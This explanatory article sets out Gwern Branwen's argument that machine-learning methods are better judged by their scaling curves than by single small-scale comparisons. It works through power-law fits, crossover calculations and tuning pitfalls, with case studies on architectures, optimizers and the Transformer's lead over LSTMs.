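# Judging machine-learning methods by scaling curves instead of single results: Gwern Branwen's advice

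## What does Gwern advise, and how does it build on Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"?

Machine-learning researchers usually present a new method by training one model with it and one without it, then reporting which did better. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who covers AI and other subjects at Gwern.net, thinks readers learn little from such a comparison when it comes from a single small experiment. He would rather see how each method's error falls as models grow and train on more data, because many advantages that appear in small models shrink or reverse in large ones.

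Gwern's advice is scattered across a long 2020 essay, an interview and several years of forum comments, so any short statement of it, including "compare curves, not scores", is a paraphrase.

### Compute, loss and scaling curves

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Loss is the model's average prediction error on data that it did not see in training, so lower is better. A researcher who trains the same kind of model at several sizes and plots loss against compute has drawn a scaling curve. For neural networks the points often lie close to a power law:

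loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is compute. The constant *a* sets how high the curve starts, and the exponent *b* sets how fast loss falls as compute grows.

Suppose a clever method has a constant of 3 and an exponent of 0.05, while a plain method has a constant of 4 and an exponent of 0.10. These numbers are invented, and one unit of compute is the amount the smallest experiment uses.

| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
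|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, clever method | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 | 2.12 |
| Loss, plain method | 4.00 | 3.18 | 2.52 | 2.00 |

A laboratory that can afford only the experiments in the first two columns would publish the clever method and drop the plain one. The curves meet between 100 and 1,000 units, at a point called the crossover, and the plain method's lead keeps growing after that. The first sign of this is in the second column, where the gap has narrowed from 1.00 to about 0.50.

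Lowering the constant in a scaling law saves money at every size, but unlike improving the exponent, it doesn't change how the cost of further progress grows. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* compares this to computer science, where nobody considers it great progress to keep lowering the constant in front of an exponential-time algorithm.

### Sutton's argument

The idea that rankings change with compute is older than Branwen's essay. Its best-known statement comes from Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation outperform others in the end, by a large margin.

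Sutton's explanation is that most researchers have worked "as if the computation available to the agent were constant". If it were, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways left to improve a program. But the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, and far more of it becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. The researcher has then tuned a method to much less computation than is now available.

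Sutton's first example is chess. For years, most computer-chess researchers tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game's special structure. The system that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 instead used massive, deep search, with special hardware and software. Researchers who had relied on chess knowledge took the result badly, saying that brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go some 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

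He draws a common pattern from these cases. Researchers build knowledge into their programs, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying. In the long run this approach plateaus and even holds up further progress. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. He says that knowledge and computation usually conflict, though they need not. Researchers who spend time encoding expertise have less time to work on scaling, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it less able to use extra compute.

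This can be restated in terms of a power law, where built-in knowledge gives a method a low constant and the later plateau reflects a poor exponent. Sutton does not use these terms, and his essay contains no curves. His evidence is a handful of famous contests whose outcomes he already knew. The essay gives a researcher in the middle of a project good reason to be suspicious of a method that relies on built-in knowledge, but no way to tell whether that particular method will plateau, or when.

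### What the 2020 essay adds

In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in 2024, Branwen recalled that in the 2000s he thought it ludicrous to expect the right algorithms to turn up once computers were fast enough, because algorithms seemed to him to require deep insight. He changed his mind gradually as neural networks kept improving with more data and processors, and he treated the language model GPT-3 as the crucial test.

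OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 117 times as many as GPT-2. Branwen's essay of that year, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, is largely a response to it. He had expected the scaling curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, at which point further growth might be hard to justify, but they did not. A few months earlier, OpenAI's researchers had fitted power laws to much smaller models, and GPT-3 continued the trend several orders of magnitude further.

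He used the formula loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048), where *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day). GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.73. Because the exponent is so small, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by only about 10%. He calculated a loss of about 1.24 for a hypothetical successor with a thousand times GPT-3's compute.

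That last figure shows how much an extrapolation can depend on the choice of formula. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper fitted a different law, which includes a minimum loss that no amount of compute removes. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* (2022) shows that the two laws behave alike over a certain range but very differently far beyond it, because the newer curve levels off at 1.69. The two teams measured loss on different text, so 1.69 does not strictly rule out 1.24. Still, an extrapolation of three orders of magnitude is much less certain than the observation that GPT-3 matched the earlier curve's prediction.

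The reception of GPT-3 illustrates the advice, because critics and admirers judged the same results differently. In a follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled that many readers scoffed at the waste of training a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks, while others complained that it did not even set records. These readers compared GPT-3's scores with those of the best specialised systems of the day. Branwen asked whether the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 matched the trend, and what the trend implied for the next model.

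Three remarks in *The Scaling Hypothesis* come closer to advice about methods. Branwen places GPT-3 in a line of results where "the curves cross" (the quotation marks are his), meaning that a neural method trails at first and overtakes its rivals as data accumulates. His examples are studies of language processing published between 2001 and 2017.

Branwen also discusses optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's parameters after each batch of training examples. He says people usually train very large models with a simple one such as Adam. It needs less memory, and the many elaborate alternatives researchers have invented "lose their advantages as batch sizes increase". Those advantages are the kind of small-scale win he distrusts. He makes the point in half a sentence, without an experiment or figure to support it, so it is better read as an example than as evidence.

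In the essay's ninth footnote, Branwen praises work in which one team obtains a scaling curve by training a series of models under controlled conditions, now usually called a sweep. He contrasts this with Thompson and colleagues (2020), who by his description tried to infer scaling from numbers that happened to appear in very different research papers. In his judgement, the resulting curves "barely predict anything" and seriously overestimate how much compute progress requires. Whether or not the criticism is fair, his methodological point is sound. Models from unrelated papers differ in their data, their code and how carefully they were tuned, as well as in compute, so a line through their results mixes the effects of all these differences. In a sweep, the team holds the other factors fixed, or adjusts them by a stated rule, so the slope reflects scale.

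### The 2023 comments

Branwen gave the fullest statement of his advice in an argument that began in 2023, when a LessWrong user posted about *Textbooks Are All You Need*. This Microsoft Research paper described a small code-writing model trained on carefully selected and synthetic text, and the user suggested that its good results were evidence against Branwen's faith in scale. The argument soon moved to MLP-Mixers, very simple image-processing networks that Branwen had praised two years earlier. His opponent pointed out that more structured networks were still more efficient, and that people had tried the simple ones with little success.

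Branwen replied that such a record was no surprise. He argued that a more general architecture begins with "a worse constant, but similar or better scaling", and that researchers then neglect it in favour of whatever currently tops the benchmarks. His opponent responded with figures showing that a standard image network did better for the same compute. Branwen answered that he had predicted a worse constant. If the simple design had both a better constant and a similar exponent, he said, there would be no debate, because it would already be replacing its rivals.

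If a promising method should be expected to do poorly at small scale, then no small experiment could count against it, and defenders of any failed idea could say it just needs more compute. The exponent avoids this problem because researchers can measure it without first building the largest model. Branwen applied this standard to MegaByte, a network from Meta that works on raw bytes of text. He doubted the design, but wrote that wins on a benchmark for long inputs or "exponents in scaling law sweeps" would get his attention. He also named sweeps as an example of research with long-term value, and complained that most papers offer special-case tweaks or a complicated architecture that saves a small constant factor.

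His formula is less precise than it sounds. Under a pure power law, a method with a worse constant needs a better exponent to catch up. If the exponents are merely similar, both curves fall at about the same rate and the gap stays proportionally about the same. Perhaps he meant that engineers can improve a neglected method's constant later, and he did stress how little work had gone into MLP-Mixers. He also warned that badly chosen training settings or simple design flaws can ruin a method's scaling. This is true, but it gives the method's defenders another excuse for poor results. He conceded that an opponent might fairly reply that in the long run we are all dead, but he gave the simple designs about a decade before he would start to worry.

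### From a historical lesson to a measurement

The general point is now almost common knowledge. *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* (Raffel, 2026), written to reassure academics disheartened by colleagues in industry, cites *The Bitter Lesson*, and Raffel takes it as given that methods gain or lose relevance with scale. But knowing that some rankings of methods will reverse does not help anyone predict which ones.

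Branwen adds a way to judge one method at a time. Sutton describes whole families of methods over decades and judges them after the outcome is known. A sweep trains a single method and a plain baseline at several sizes each, yielding two exponents that others can check. Branwen did not invent the technique. Researchers at Baidu published scaling curves in 2017, in what he thinks should have been the most important paper of that year, and OpenAI published its own in 2020. His contribution was to insist that such curves should decide which methods deserve attention.

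Sutton sorts methods by how much human knowledge they contain, whereas Gwern advises judging them by their scaling curves, regardless of where the methods came from. An intricate, hand-designed component therefore passes if its advantage holds or grows with compute, and a general method fails if its curve flattens.

Branwen's own views on recurrent networks show why this matters. These were the standard design for language before the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3. In 2020 he thought that "even RNNs probably would've worked" at GPT-3's scale, and that the transformer's benefit was mostly efficiency. By 2021 he argued that recurrent networks had a bad exponent and did poorly beyond about 100 million parameters, and he doubted anyone could train one of GPT-3's size. He now held that a human invention, the transformer, had changed the slope. This later position fits his advice much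 better, because if all reasonable designs eventually performed equally well, a sweep could reveal little beyond differences in how much compute they needed.

Small experiments can also make good ideas look bad. In the interview, Branwen gave the example of residual networks, a design with shortcut connections between layers that transformed deep learning in 2015. He said someone had published the idea in 1988 and it worked, but at a scale too small for any real use, so people forgot it. A researcher who can do only a few training runs, he said, will typically pick a bad setting, conclude that the idea fails and move on.

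### The advice without the scaling hypothesis

The essay takes its title from a much bolder claim, which Branwen calls the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks on varied data, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. General intelligence would then need no further deep insight. In the weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind in 2020, researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, using large amounts of compute to search for them.

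A reader can reject the strong hypothesis and still accept the advice. Comparing methods by their curves requires only that rankings sometimes change with scale, and that a trend over several sizes predicts those changes better than one measurement. Neither premise implies anything about where the trend leads. If anything, someone who holds the weak version has more use for sweeps, because they have more candidate algorithms to choose between.

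The two claims also rest on different evidence. GPT-3's loss was on the curve, as predicted, but that prediction did not cover what a model with a given loss would be able to do. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen asks what future scaled-up models would learn, and answers that he does not know and knows of nobody who does.

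## How do you compare two methods by their scaling curves?

Apart from Chinchilla's, the scaling laws in the previous section head towards zero, as if a laboratory could remove all error by spending enough. Real losses cannot do that, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would often guess the next word wrongly. Researchers therefore usually fit a formula with a floor:

L = E + A·c^(−α)

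L is the loss, c the compute, A the constant, α the exponent and E the floor. Only the part of the loss above E follows a power law.

A researcher can't observe E directly and has to estimate it along with A and α, from models whose losses are all still well above it. The estimate of E has a large effect on the exponent. Suppose a method's true curve is 1.7 + c^(−0.15). Over the first hundredfold increase in compute, its loss falls from 2.70 to 2.20. Fitting a power law without a floor to those two points gives an exponent of about 0.044, less than a third of the true 0.15. Two exponents are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula and the same held-out data.

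### Parallel, converging and crossing curves

If two methods share the same E, a researcher can subtract it and plot both curves on logarithmic axes, where each becomes a straight line with slope −α. Equal exponents give parallel lines. The worse method then needs a fixed multiple of the better method's compute to match it at any scale, and this multiple is called the compute multiplier. If the method that starts out worse has the larger exponent, the lines converge and the multiplier shrinks. The lines will eventually cross, but this matters in practice only if they cross at an amount of compute that someone will use.

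In this invented example, one unit of c is 10¹⁸ FLOP, enough to train a language model of about 90 million parameters on 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. Each loss given is the amount above E.

- New method: 1.00·c^(−0.05)
- Plain baseline: 1.10·c^(−0.06)

At c = 1 the new method leads, 1.00 to 1.10. The curves meet where c^0.01 = 1.10, which gives c = 1.1^100, or about 13,800. That is 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train an 11-billion-parameter model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

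If the baseline's exponent is 0.055 instead of 0.06, the crossover moves to 1.1^200 units, or about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A laboratory planning a run of 10²⁴ FLOP should then choose the new method, though it should choose the baseline if the exponent is 0.06. An error of 0.005 in one exponent could therefore lead it to choose the wrong method.

If both exponents are 0.05, the curves never cross. The baseline needs 1.1^(1/0.05) = 1.1^20, or about 6.7 times as much compute, to match the new method at every scale. The table gives the compute multiplier in all three cases.

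| New method's compute, c | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline exponent 0.050 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Baseline exponent 0.055 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Baseline exponent 0.060 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

A researcher who ran one experiment at c = 1 would see the same two losses, 1.00 and 1.10, in every row. Even at c = 100, the baseline's loss differs by only about 2% from one row to the next. The gap in loss can also mislead. With equal exponents, it halves between c = 1 and c = 1,000,000 because both curves are approaching the floor, but the baseline still needs 6.7 times the compute to match the new method.

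### Choosing a baseline and matching compute

The baseline should be the plain method that people would otherwise use, with its current best training recipe. Both methods should train on the same data and predict the same held-out text. They must also split the text into tokens the same way, because the constants in a scaling law depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*).

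Their paper also gives the usual estimate of training compute, which is about 6ND FLOP for a transformer with N parameters trained on D tokens. Comparing two methods at equal parameters or equal training examples can be unfair when one uses more compute per example. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, with MaMMUT, which also learns to write the captions and passes each text through the network twice. The compute needed to train a large CLIP model on 12.8 billion examples is enough to train the corresponding MaMMUT model on only 10.6 billion.

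Each method also needs a sensible split of its compute between size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper, wrote the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

For a given compute budget C = 6ND, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D to C^(α/(α+β)). The loss above E then follows a single power law, falling as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β are both 0.3, the compute exponent is 0.15. The simple formula at the start of this section therefore describes a method only when each model in the sweep is roughly the best size for its compute budget.

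### Tuning both methods at every scale

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute (C) should go into larger models, with parameters (N) growing as C^0.73 and training tokens (D) as only C^0.27. In a well-known correction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that N and D should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

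Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. Researchers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. They took the losses for shorter training from the middle of a run, when the learning rate was still high, which made shorter training look worse than it was. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters.

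Porian and colleagues later reproduced the 2020 result by copying its setup (*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, 2024). They found that the split depended on how the two teams counted parameters, how long they warmed up the learning rate at the start of a run, and whether they tuned the settings separately for each model size. Lowering the learning rate mattered little. The first explanation of the error was therefore partly wrong, and a setting that seemed harmless had changed the slope.

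Luke Metz gives a smaller example in *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*. He trained a simple image classifier with three hidden layers, chose a learning rate using networks 64 to 256 units wide, and used it for all other widths. The losses of eight models fell on a straight line covering more than two orders of magnitude in width. At a width just over one order of magnitude larger, the loss was far worse than the line predicted. Metz then trained 12 widths at 12 learning rates, with three random starts each, and found that the best learning rate shrinks as the network widens. A smaller learning rate would have brought the large model's loss close to the prediction.

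In Metz's case, poor tuning hurt the largest model and made the method appear to stop scaling. Poor tuning of the smallest models instead raises the left end of the curve, which steepens the slope and makes the method appear to scale better than it does. In the invented example, the baseline has an exponent of 0.055. If a team trains it at c = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and poor tuning makes the loss above E in the smallest run 4% too high, the fitted exponent becomes 0.060. The predicted crossover then drops about a thousandfold, from 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10²³.

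Both methods therefore need comparable tuning effort at each scale. Nezhurina and colleagues searched over batch size, learning rate and warm-up for every training run, and found this especially important in runs with few examples.

### Fitting the curves and testing the fit

Random variation alone can produce an error of that size. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses from 485 language models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. They report that models trained in the same way from different random starts can differ by up to 4% in loss. One model with an unlucky random start can spoil a fit, and the usual check of leaving out some of the data does not reveal which model caused the problem. They recommend using at least five models, and often prefer more small models to fewer large ones.

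They also recommend fitting to losses recorded during training as well as final losses, after discarding the first 10 billion tokens. For two of the model families they studied, discarding those tokens cut the prediction error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. This advice is in tension with the Kaplan episode, in which losses from the middle of a run were a suspected source of error. One way around this is to train at a constant learning rate, save the model at several points, and continue briefly from each saved copy while lowering the rate. This produces several complete shorter runs with a fraction of the compute needed to train each from scratch.

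Choshen and colleagues measured how well a scaling law predicts one model's loss, which is harder than ranking two methods. They note that the ranking may still be correct if both methods' laws err in the same direction.

The largest runs should be used to test the fitted curves. Nezhurina and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs below a chosen amount of compute, then measured the curves' prediction error on the runs above it. They also predicted that a large CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion examples would classify 79.6% of images correctly, with a 95% interval from 78.8% to 80.4%. Another team had already measured 79.2%. This check matters most when the fitted curves cross, as they do for CLIP and MaMMUT.

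### Reporting the uncertainty

A held-out run tests the curve only up to the scale of that run, so beyond it a reader needs to know how much the exponent could vary. Even careful teams have got this wrong. The Chinchilla paper gave an interval only about 0.001 wide for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, argued that this was implausibly narrow, and the original team acknowledged the point. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes recovering the data from the published figure and refitting the law to many random resamples of the runs. This gave an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the reported width.

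The central estimate remains 0.50, so the advice to grow size and data together still stands. Some error is acceptable when deciding how to split compute, but an interval that wide on the loss exponent would leave the invented comparison above undecided.

Different curves can fit even good data equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of runs for alternative curves that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. Equally good curves gave predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

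Some of this came from fitting software that does not always find the best curve. But in a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer an algorithm that finds the highest and lowest predictions among all nearly optimal fits. Someone comparing two methods could use it to report a range of possible crossovers. A range from 10²² FLOP to no crossover at all would be a valid result, and a single figure would hide that uncertainty.

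### How small can the models be?

Most academics could make little use of this if sweeps required large models. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of the field, found that many scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that small models mislead mainly because researchers tune them badly. They trained language models of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings, fitted a scaling law to the models with up to 34 million parameters, and tested it on the larger ones. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably, and with 64, the law was clear but imprecise. With 256, it accurately predicted the loss at 268 million parameters, about eight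 times the size of the largest model used for the fit.

Small models need so many attempts because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts would all miss that region about 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% at the larger. A team that gives every size the same few attempts will therefore tend to tune its small models worse than its large ones, which makes the method's loss appear to fall faster with size than it would if all the models were equally well tuned.

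Lourie and colleagues are more cautious about long extrapolations. When they repeated the fit with independent samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely. Far beyond the data, the comparison between two methods therefore depends mostly on these uncertain estimates of E.

Lourie and colleagues' own test case shows the difficulty. Normalisation layers keep the signals inside a network in a stable range, and a transformer can apply them before each main block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. In the new experiments, pre-norm scaled better over the sizes tested. At larger sizes, pre-norm stays ahead if both designs are assumed to have the same E, but post-norm eventually wins if each has its own. They chose pre-norm, partly because it was also easier to tune. Their choice is reasonable,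 but they already knew the accepted answer, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

Very small models may also follow a different slope. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) reports on 90 image classifiers with 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters. Their scaling exponents were 1.4 to 2 times as large as the one Kaplan and colleagues found for language model size, though the two studies measured different kinds of error. The slope shrank as the models grew, and one design had almost stopped improving at the largest size. The experiment used a small image collection and a single training recipe, so limited data or poor tuning might explain some of the flattening. Whatever the cause, a slope measured only on very small models may not hold for larger ones.

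### What a researcher with one GPU can do

A 4-million-parameter language model trains in under an hour on one GPU. Larger models are trained on proportionally more data, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

By those figures, 256 runs at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters take about a third as much compute as a single billion-parameter run. The small runs total roughly 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per method, or more than eight days on a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. Small models seldom use a GPU that fully, so comparing two methods is possible but will probably take weeks or months.

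A researcher can save time by doing more runs at some model sizes than at others. Lourie and colleagues calculated how errors affect the prediction when there are four evenly spaced sizes and the target is one step beyond them. An error at the largest size shifts the prediction by its full amount, an error at the smallest shifts it by half, and an error at the second size has almost no effect. Their formula assigns the most runs to the smallest size and most of the compute to the largest. They have not yet tried this plan. They also suggest using a few widely separated sizes, such as 4 and 34 million parameters for the fit and 134 million for the test. Larger models are easier to tune, so the test might need far fewer runs. Sixteen runs at 134 million parameters would use a quarter of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

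A researcher can use such a sweep to tell whether a method's compute multiplier grew, held steady or shrank over a roughly thousandfold range of compute, and whether the fitted curve predicted the result at the held-out size. If the researcher publishes these findings with the individual runs, a better-funded team could extend the curve instead of starting again. A crossover predicted at thousands of times more compute is only a reason to run a larger test.

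The procedure suits changes to the model or the optimizer. If the methods differ in their training data, equal loss doesn't imply similar abilities, so the comparison needs other measures. Small runs can still help. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* examines 23 ways of selecting training data and finds that rankings from small models trained with one fixed configuration can be misleading. Lowering the learning rate in the small runs produced rankings close to those from large, fully tuned models.

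## Do methods that win at small scale lose their lead at larger scale?

Some methods do lose their lead. Branwen cites *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) for his remark that "the curves cross". The paper compares neural networks with the older statistical approach to translation, which pieces sentences together from short phrases. Koehn and Knowles trained both kinds of system to translate English into Spanish on 0.4 million to 385.7 million words, doubling the amount each time. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, so a higher score is better.

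On the smallest set, the neural system scored 1.6 and the statistical one 16.4, and the neural output was fluent Spanish unrelated to the source sentence. The curves met at about 15 million words, and on the full set the neural system led by 31.1 to 28.4.

This crossover is in data rather than compute, but it has the form Branwen describes. But the neural system's final lead was less secure than it looks. The statistical system reached 30.4 when Koehn and Knowles gave it an extra language model built from two billion words. The statistical approach stayed ahead on sentences longer than about 60 word fragments and on most text unlike the training data.

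### Ten architectures on the same text

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 language models using ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the loss for five of the architectures. Compute varies somewhat between architectures with the same size label.

| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
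| Plain Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |
| MLP-Mixer | – | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.61 |

Lightweight convolutions, which combine each word only with its neighbours, nearly matched the plain Transformer at the smallest size but trailed it by 0.26 at the largest. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, led very slightly at the smallest size but trailed by 0.06 at the largest. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen called such searches a waste of compute compared with scaling up a standard model, and this result fits his view.

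The plain Transformer had the steepest fitted slope of all the designs, but not the lowest loss at every compute budget. Some designs kept their lead at larger sizes. For example, a Transformer with a mixture-of-softmaxes output layer stayed 0.04 to 0.05 ahead from Small to XL, though at XL it used about 75% more compute.

Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps with the same kind of learning-rate schedule, so some designs may have done poorly because the settings didn't suit them. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only part of the network, had a lead of 0.46 at Tiny and 0.05 at Large, then fell behind. Scale alone may not explain this decline, because the Tiny version used nearly three times the plain model's compute, and Tay and colleagues say they scaled up the largest version badly.

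Later work suggests the opposite. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary ones grows with compute. One estimates a compute multiplier of about 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other about 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ on the size of the gain, but a lab that had trusted the 2022 curve would have rejected a design that is now common in large language models.

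### Do better optimizers keep their advantage?

Most laboratories train language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer. Papers proposing a replacement often claim that it trains up to twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning AdamW as carefully as the alternatives. They found that much of the claimed gain came from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

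After tuning, the best alternatives to AdamW were Muon, Soap and similar optimizers, which treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every parameter separately. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues measured speed by tokens rather than compute, and each step with these optimizers can take up to 10% more compute, so the compute saving at that size may be close to zero. Their fitted scaling law predicts that Muon would be slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

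Branwen described this pattern in his remark on optimizers, but the decline may be a tuning error. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a rule to adjust the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) as the network grew. Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with the right rule, but quickly lost their advantage with the wrong one.

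Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer on models of up to about 500 million parameters and extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion. They checked the extrapolation with a full search for AdamW, but describe no such check for Muon. If Muon's settings were slightly worse, its lead would seem to shrink. A small difference in loss would be enough because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, with an exponent of 0.05 a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in estimated compute. Neither comparison settles what happens in much larger models.

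In a third comparison, some optimizers lost their lead at larger scale while others gained one. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that Lion and Signum, which use only the sign of each update, can beat AdamW when batches are large enough, but lose that advantage in a model of 720 million parameters. AdEMAMix and MARS moved well ahead of the other optimizers at that size. Branwen had attributed such lost advantages to growing batches, but larger batches had helped Lion and Signum.

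People at large laboratories describe many more methods that fail at larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. Outsiders can't check how many, because laboratories seldom publish these failures.

### The Transformer's growing lead

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of a widely cited estimate that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from by removing important innovations from a modern Transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less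 than a factor of 10. Published estimates for others, such as better data and tokenizers, added less than another factor of 10, leaving a factor of at least 200 unexplained.

They then trained a range of sizes of Transformers and LSTMs, the leading recurrent networks before the Transformer. The Transformer's loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 fell with an exponent of 0.093, and the LSTM's with 0.067. A Transformer with early-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements barely changed the slope.

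The Transformer's compute multiplier keeps growing with scale because the exponents differ. Epoch AI reports a multiplier of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading 2023 model. At that scale, they attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6 to innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360, compared with their earlier total of 6,930. Either total explains most of the 22,000 on a logarithmic scale, and in both versions scale-dependent changes account for almost 90% of the explained part.

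The results only partly support Branwen's advice. A test at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have badly underestimated the Transformer's advantage, but the Transformer would still have come out ahead. The two fitted curves meet near 10¹³ FLOP, which a modern GPU can process in a fraction of a second. The gains from most of the other innovations neither grew nor vanished with scale, so one careful small test would have been enough to estimate them about correctly. However, Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested changes that the field had kept, which are unlikely to include methods that looked good in small models and failed in large ones.

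Branwen remarked in 2020 that RNNs probably would have worked at GPT-3's scale. If the fitted curves hold at GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, an LSTM trained with that much compute would match a Transformer trained with about a thousandth of it. The LSTM would need about 12,000 times GPT-3's compute to match a Transformer trained with GPT-3's compute. Its loss would still have fallen steadily, so the remark is true in a weak sense, but nobody could have paid for an LSTM equivalent to GPT-3. Branwen's later view that recurrent networks have a bad exponent fits these results much better.

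Epoch AI mainly objects to how far the results are extrapolated. The experiments used 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, yet the conclusions extend to about 10²³. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. The growth of the Transformer's lead is better supported than its predicted size, because the lead already grew within the range they tested.

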